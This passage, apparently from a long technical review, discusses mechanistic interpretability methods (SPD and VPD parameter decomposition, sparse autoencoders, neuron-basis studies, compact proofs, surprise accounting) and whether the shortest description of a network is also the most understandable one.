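where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays intact, while one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between absent and intact. One loss penalises any change in the network's output, and another penalises high values of g. The predicted importances can therefore be low only where removal is harmless.

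SPD recovered the known mechanisms in the toy networks used to test APD, and in two harder ones that APD could hardly decompose. Because every subcomponent has rank one, SPD needs no loss term for rank. Grouping subcomponents into larger components is a separate step, which was easy for toy networks with known mechanisms.

Random removal may almost never hit on a harmful combination among thousands of subcomponents. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a 2026 method by Bushnaq and colleagues, therefore also searches for the values of r that damage the output most and trains the subcomponents to withstand them. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, dividing its 24 weight matrices (excluding those that convert between tokens and activations) into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these remained in use, and on average 205 were important for a given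 token.

| Subcomponents in the model | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 |
| All at full strength | 2.72 |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Only those with nonzero importance | 2.94 |

The last two rows suggest that the label "unimportant" is only approximately right. The model predicts better with the unimportant subcomponents at random strengths than without them, so together they still contribute something.

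The adversarial results show a larger gap. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, compared with 67 when the researchers set all weight matrices to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be too strict a demand, because unused circuits add small amounts of noise that normally cancel, and an adversary can keep only the noise that pushes in one direction. They don't know how much robustness is enough. But the argument against splitting depends on unused components being removable in any combination, and this decomposition meets that condition only against weak adversaries.

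### Sparsity, error and splitting in a language model

To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's MLP layers with sparse reconstructions. VPD increased the prediction loss less than transcoders did at the same sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active units per weight matrix, active units per reconstructed layer, or total parameters in the active units. The last measure is closest to a description length because it accounts for the fact that a VPD subcomponent has more parameters than a latent in a per-layer transcoder.

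VPD's advantage over the transcoders came partly from the training objective. The transcoders had learned to reproduce each layer's output, while VPD had learned to preserve the model's predictions. When the researchers trained transcoders on predictions as well, the best ones beat VPD under the conditions they were trained in. With 16 active latents per layer, one kind increased the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But when the researchers changed how errors passed from one layer to the next, the increase in loss for these transcoders became 3 to 20 times as large. VPD's stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 under all three test conditions. VPD's description is therefore less specialised to one way of measuring the error, though it isn't the most accurate at a given sparsity.

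The splitting experiment bears most directly on granularity. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents (about 19,500 to 156,000). The number in use (active at least once per million tokens) stayed between roughly 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. In the transcoders, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, from about 4,000 to 32,000. None of the SAE experiments on language models described so far found a count that stops growing in this way.

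A second measurement is less convincing than it looks, because VPD subcomponents generally match poorly between runs. The researchers counted how many units of a small decomposition had more than one match in a larger one, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output directions. The share was 57 percent for single-layer transcoders and 2.7 percent for VPD. But when two VPD runs differed only in random seed, the average best cosine similarity was about 0.5 for the reading and writing directions and 0.28 for whole rank-one matrices. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81 on one version and 0.61 on the other. Many VPD subcomponents may therefore have had no match, which would also keep the number with several matches low.

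So the number of subcomponents seems more stable than their identity, as with SAEs of equal width trained from different seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions.

VPD removes the dependence on width seen in SAEs, but the number of subcomponents it finds still depends on the penalties and other settings the researcher chooses. A weak penalty on frequent use tends to produce fewer subcomponents, which mix several roles, and the penalty on importance determines how many are active at once. In SPD, too strong an importance penalty even produced spurious splitting. The researchers later found that the splitting largely disappeared when they stopped the training procedure from multiplying subcomponents by negative numbers.

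### Where the bits remain

VPD addresses the problem of cats and cars by penalising frequent use. For a subcomponent that is important on N tokens, the penalty grows roughly as N log₂ N, slightly faster than N. Suppose "cat" and "car" are each important on N different tokens. Two separate subcomponents contribute 2N log₂ N to the penalty. A single subcomponent for both is important on 2N tokens and contributes 2N log₂(2N), which is 2N more. Training therefore favours keeping them separate, even when their sum has rank one.

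Bushnaq and colleagues justify this penalty by counting the bits needed to store a subcomponent's parameters. Storing each parameter with b bits leaves a rounding error proportional to 2^(−b). The resulting output error grows as some power n of the rounding error and adds up over all the tokens that use the subcomponent. To keep the total output error below a limit, each parameter needs another 1/n bits of precision every time the number of uses doubles.

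However, a sender who transmits the dictionary once also sends the extra precision only once, whereas the penalty counts it at every use. Address length, by contrast, favors merging "cat" and "car". In a code that gives common components shorter addresses, merging the two doubles the frequency and saves one bit per use. So description length can justify either separating or merging them, depending on which bits are counted. The researchers write that they chose the form of the penalty largely by experimenting.

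An explicit description length returns only after training, when Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents from different matrices into full components. With k groups, the length is the sum over groups of

(number of tokens on which the group is active) × (log₂ k + α × rank)

A group is active when any of its subcomponents is active. The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, usually choosing from the pairs whose merger shortens the description most. It continues until one group remains, then returns to the point where merging stopped shortening the description. In one resulting component, subcomponents from two attention layers all respond to left angle brackets.

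This is APD's formula again, with the receivers described more clearly. One receiver gets descriptions of many tokens and already has the components, so it needs only their addresses. Another gets the description of a single token and also needs the matrices of the active components, whose size grows with their rank. This answers the earlier objection about unused information, but it makes α very large if taken literally. A rank-one piece of an MLP matrix in this model contains 3,840 numbers, or about 27,000 bits at 7 bits each. By the merging rule, two such pieces would have to be active together in more than 99.9 percent of their uses for merging to shorten the description.

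In practice, α reflects how much the researchers care about each kind of length, and they didn't tune it carefully. They rarely used the groups, because single subcomponents were usually interpretable. The grouping ignores links between positions in the text, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act on different tokens.

Description length therefore motivates VPD's training losses, but training doesn't minimise a number of bits. Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, including how subcomponents interact at the neurons' nonlinear functions, and they regard the description length of the parameters in use as only a proxy for the length of that description. They say that no principled, general measure of a subcomponent's computational simplicity exists yet.

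### Neurons as a short description

Braun and colleagues had argued that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is accurate but unnecessarily long, and that its units mix unrelated roles. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a study from Goodfire, the company behind VPD, challenges both points. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model, which runs only some of its blocks of neurons on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of these neurons' activations to zero on each pass increased the prediction loss by only 2.9 percent.

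Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they evaluated. Most neurons had a single computational role, or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect. From the description alone, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Simulating strong activations from the descriptions repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. Some neurons had several unrelated roles, but Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If so, the input may often make clear which role is active.

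Under a two-part code, neurons also have the advantage that the sender needn't transmit a dictionary, because a receiver who has the network already has every neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Sending every activation might take 8 bits per neuron, including the sign. If only the strongest 7.8 percent matter, identifying them takes about 0.4 bits per neuron, averaged over all neurons, and sending their values takes about 0.6. The total is about 1 bit per neuron, an eighth of what sending every activation takes.

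The results above are counts and shares of active units, not totals in bits, so they allow only a rough comparison with VPD. The 67-million-parameter model has 12,288 MLP neurons. If 7.8 percent of them were enough there too, identifying them would take about 4,900 bits per token. Identifying 205 of VPD's roughly 10,000 subcomponents takes about 1,400 bits per token, and the subcomponents also cover the attention layers. But the sender must first transmit the 15 to 38 million numbers that the subcomponents contain. At 7 bits per number, VPD's description becomes the shorter one only after roughly 30,000 to 80,000 tokens.

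Over a billion tokens, the dictionary hardly matters, and VPD would seem to have the shorter description. But keeping only the important subcomponents increased the loss by 8.5 percent, about three times the increase for neurons in Qwen. The share of neurons that matter may also be very different in a small model without separate experts. A fair comparison would count the bits for both descriptions in the same network and allow the same increase in loss.

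## Is the shortest description also the most understandable one?

Counting the bits needed to describe the same network with neurons and with VPD would show which description is shorter. A short description might also be easy for people to understand, capture regularities in the data, or match what the network uses in its computation, but each of these needs separate evidence.

### Why a short code can be unreadable

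Good compression shortens a file by removing predictable patterns, which also makes the file unreadable. If a reader could predict some of the remaining digits from the others, the sender could have shortened the file further. The digits of an ideally compressed file therefore look random, and a person learns nothing from them without running the decoder.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, suggest local decodability as a separate requirement, meaning that a person can look up one part of an explanation without working through the rest. Shorter codes generally make such lookups harder. They count independent additivity as a requirement of this kind. For example, when two causes usually occurred together, a joint code took 0.68 bits per input. Separate codes took 0.94 bits but let a reader learn about one cause without decoding the other.

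### Conciseness among other virtues

Two research teams explained how small networks solve the same mathematical task. Both explanations looked valid, but they proposed contradictory mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this case to argue that the field needs criteria for choosing between explanations, and they draw such criteria from the philosophy of science.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity one of the three most important virtues of an explanation. Another is fruitfulness, which is success in predicting new observations. Simplicity comes in several forms, including parsimony, which is the number of things an explanation refers to, and conciseness, which is its length in bits. L0 therefore measures the parsimony of an SAE's explanation, and description length measures its conciseness.

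The third is being hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes when the goddess Demeter misses her daughter is easy to vary, because other gods and other motives would do just as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is hard to vary, because every detail is needed. Formally, an explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit increases

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k is a measure of complexity. If k is a length in bits, this is the two-part description length with its sign reversed. A hard-to-vary explanation is then one that no small edit can shorten, so MDL already covers more of the list than simplicity alone.

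Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate several methods on how well they take each virtue into account, using a written rubric and their own judgement rather than measurements. They credit SAEs with making testable claims and being checked on new data, but doubt that SAE explanations are hard to vary. Some latents help reconstruct activations without affecting the network's output, so a researcher could change them freely. Researchers also widen dictionaries or allow more active latents without a clear reason.

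Ayonrinde and Jaburi give description length too much credit when they say it solves three problems: undesired splitting, the choice of width, and ties between explanations. A code that treats latents separately still favours splitting features that often occur together, and for GPT-4 the estimated best width was far beyond any that researchers can train. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do accept that description length may not pick out features that matter to the network's behaviour.

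### Proof length as a measure of understanding

They think more highly of compact proofs, which score an explanation by how much it shortens a proof about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers that they trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Average accuracy was 99.92 percent. Each transformer has a single layer with one attention head, which moves information between positions in the input. The networks attend about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one, and copy the number they attend to.

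Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute that guarantee, so their measure, unlike a bit count, includes the work of using an explanation. The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million inputs. A shorter one uses the network's structure to show that checking inputs with at most three different numbers is enough. Even shorter proofs treat all sufficiently small numbers alike and assume the worst about them.

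| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Small numbers grouped | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Small numbers grouped, attention simplified | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The last column, their measure of missing understanding, is the number of values someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. Without any assumptions, they would need 64 outputs for each of 16.8 million inputs.

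Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values unexplained. This follows partly from the definitions, since a proof has to check whatever its assumptions do not settle. The pattern also does not hold among the shortest proofs. The last proof in the table leaves about half as many values unexplained as the one above it but takes about twice as many operations. Proofs of the same length provide better evidence. Several of them assume that one matrix, which determines where the network attends, has rank one. The guarantee was stronger for networks that came closer to meeting this assumption, so a more accurate explanation gave a better proof.

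None of this shows that people understood the networks better. Gross and colleagues note that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. The method also has trouble with small errors that follow no known pattern. The largest rank-one piece of the attention matrix is about 620 times as strong as the next, so dropping the rest does little harm. But that matrix is a product of several others, and a proof that simplifies each of them separately has to assume that their errors combine in the worst possible way, which makes the guarantee worthless.

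### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded this work, concluded that proofs are too strict for large networks, because it is often infeasible to prove that errors don't combine into a large one. Hilton (2024), in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, describes ARC's alternative, heuristic explanations, which assume that there is no further structure until someone points it out. For the networks that find the largest number, these explanations gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

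ARC scores such explanations in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term is the number of coincidences noted in the explanation. In ARC's example, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates has two halves that take the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

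| What the explanation points out | Explanation | Remaining surprise | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss. An OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE then has a surprisal of log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE to 78 percent. The last pattern shows that one half is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE and the surprisal falls to zero.

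Pointing out the NOT gates saves only 0.08 bits by itself, although the full explanation depends on it. A search that adds one pattern at a time and keeps only large savings would miss that explanation. Minimising description length step by step has the same weakness.

Surprise accounting also differs from MDL in what it describes. The shortest two-part code for the circuit's 256 outputs is "always TRUE", which takes a few bits but leaves the gates unexplained. The 23-bit explanation is longer because it explains why this particular circuit produces those outputs. Under surprise accounting, a lookup table adequately explains memorised facts only if no other explanation has less total surprise.

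ARC hopes to minimise total surprise by gradient descent while a network trains. For now, the accounting of surprise depends on judgement about what counts as a coincidence. In the comments on Hilton's post, someone working on it called much of it "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

### Parts, connections and the effort of interpreting them

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a workshop paper, count the effort of interpretation as a separate term. They represent a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, in which each box computes a function. A person explains the boxes one by one, and the wiring determines how the explanations combine. The explanation a box gets from its place in the diagram must agree with the one it gets from what it computes, so a label can't be merely decorative. The description length is

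bits for the wiring + bits for the boxes' functions + bits for interpreting those functions

The first two terms depend only on the diagram. In the example, a linear classifier turns 64 input values into scores for two animals and two colours. Each parameter takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
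| Animal and colour share an intermediate step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Colour no longer uses that step | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The final diagram has one fewer wire and eight fewer parameters, which saves 80 bits. It also separates colour from animal, so the shorter description is plausibly the clearer one here.

A shorter diagram could have boxes that are harder to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues derive a rule that a new diagram is an improvement only if it saves at least as many bits as the interpretation term gains. They also prove that compression always helps under a suitable code, but the proof assumes its conclusion by requiring a code in which shorter diagrams are never harder to interpret. They hope to meet this requirement by giving short codes to sparse or hierarchical diagrams, which they expect people to find easier. However, they don't measure how hard any diagram is for people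 to interpret, and the code in their example doesn't meet the requirement.

### Do fewer bits go with better scores?

Ayonrinde and colleagues offer description length as a stand-in for human interpretability, which is slow and expensive to measure. No published study appears to have tested whether, among SAEs with the same error, those with shorter descriptions are easier to interpret or better for changing a model's behaviour.

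*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and had a language model rate how interpretable the latents were. They tested steering by amplifying a latent and checking whether the steered model wrote about the corresponding concept while remaining fluent and following instructions. In about 65 percent of pairwise comparisons, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering. This association disappeared when they used only the latents with the largest effects on the model's next-token predictions. Interpretability and usefulness are thus different criteria, and a bit count may track only one of them.

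All these SAEs had about 16,000 latents, so each active latent takes up to 21 bits to describe if we use 7 bits for its strength. The totals range from about 1,050 bits per token at an L0 of 50 to 17,000 at an L0 of 820. But the SAEs also differed in error, so we can't use the study to separate the effect of a short description from that of a less accurate one.

Studies of SAE width have the same limitation. *CE-Bench* (2025) reports higher predicted interpretability for Gemma-2-2B SAEs as their width rises from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Gao and colleagues also found that wider SAEs generally did better on measures of usefulness, while the effect of L0 was more complicated. Either result could reflect lower error instead of a better choice of features. The end-to-end SAEs of Braun, Taylor and colleagues allow a fairer comparison, but they saved bits without a clear gain in interpretability.

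To test directly whether shorter descriptions are easier to understand, researchers could train SAEs of many widths and designs on one layer and tune them until all had the same effect on the model's predictions. They would then measure each SAE's description length in bits, under at least two codes, and compare it with scores for interpretation and steering. The method in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) would suit the interpretation score. An evaluator sees five short texts, four of which activate a latent, and has to find the one that doesn't. Guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time, and the score doesn't depend on the quality of a written label.

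A fair test would compare latents of similar frequency, because rare latents take few bits and may be easier to interpret for unrelated reasons. In a study of the protein model Boltz-1, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), almost none of the frequently active latents were clearly interpretable. The test would also score each SAE on the latents active in typical texts, so that thousands of rare ones didn't dominate the average.

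The test would also need SAEs that L0 and description length rank differently. According to the formula for GPT-4, widening the dictionary at a fixed error lowers both, so a good result for the widest SAE would support either criterion. Small image models, where the two criteria disagree, would be more informative, as would pairs of dictionaries with and without absorption. A combination of latents can be unclear even when each one is clear on its own, so people could read the labels of all the latents active on a text and predict, within a time limit, what the model will do next. If shorter descriptions didn't improve those predictions at equal SAE error, description length would be a poor stand-in for understanding.

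### Features of the data and features of the model

Even a description that people understand may be about the wrong thing. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, make this objection in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025). They distinguish features of the activations, which could be those that give the activations the shortest description, from features of the model, which its own computation uses. The latter could be those that give the simplest graph of causes and effects across the whole network. They support the distinction with four examples:

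- A network receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats them as unrelated. The curve shortens a description of the activations although the network makes no use of it.
- Activations lie on a curve, and an SAE divides it into 500 short segments. The network's later layers rely on 100 directions, spaced finely where precision matters and coarsely elsewhere.
- Later layers read colour and shape separately, but an SAE learns "red square", "blue circle" and the other combinations.
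- Ten neurons jointly approximate x², and only one direction in their activations affects the output. An SAE may find several others that are by-products of the calculation.

Measuring error by the effect on the network's output helps with the second and last examples, because the code can leave out details that don't affect the output. In the last example, a sender could transmit only the value of x². In the second, the code would need fine segments only where the output is sensitive. The first example remains a problem because a code can still save bits by using a regularity that the network doesn't use, such as by predicting y from x. The third also remains, since both dictionaries reproduce the activations exactly.

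The sparsity penalty in SAEs doesn't always favour latents for combinations of features. If three colours and three shapes are active at once, a dictionary of combinations needs nine active latents, while a dictionary of separate features needs six. The Apollo researchers accept this, but point out that the sparser dictionary may not be the one the network uses.

Several readers thought the title went too far. One proposed changing a suspected feature and checking whether the output changes as expected, which can expose a feature of the data that the network ignores. The researchers replied that this test is useful but not enough, because a direction close to a true feature would also pass. Another reader argued that if an SAE finds the right concepts but divides them differently from the network, a person may still be able to work out the network's own division from its later layers. The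 researchers answered that the same defence would apply to single neurons, which represent a layer's activations exactly. In their view, working out the network's division is the whole task. The reader replied that concepts are much harder to recognise in neurons, and that interpretation is translation. If "red square" and "red circle" are understandable, their combined effects reveal what the network does with red, even if the network never represents the combinations as units.

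Another reply is that data matters because the same weights could be safe in one setting and dangerous in another, so a person has to know what the inputs mean as well as how the network processes them. This is a good reason to study activations, but not to assume that their shortest description matches the computation. The researchers agree that their examples are not conclusive.

They recommend using more information about the computation, for example by decomposing the parameters. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses SAEs, but trains them in pairs, one on a layer's input and one on its output. Training also favours sparse connections between the two sets of latents, where the strength of a connection is how much a small change in an input latent changes an output latent.

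In the example of colours and shapes, which latents are favoured depends on how one counts connections. Suppose the output latents are "red", "blue", "square" and "circle". If the input latents are the four combinations, such as "red square", each connects to one colour and one shape, making eight connections. If the input latents are separate colours and shapes, each connects only to its counterpart, making four. But any single input uses two connections in both versions. For a red square, either the "red square" latent connects to both "red" and "square", or the separate "red" and "square" latents each connect to their counterpart. A penalty on the connections active for each input would therefore not distinguish the two versions, and the usual preference for fewer active latents would favour the combinations. Counting connections across the whole network would favour the separate features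 that its later layers use.
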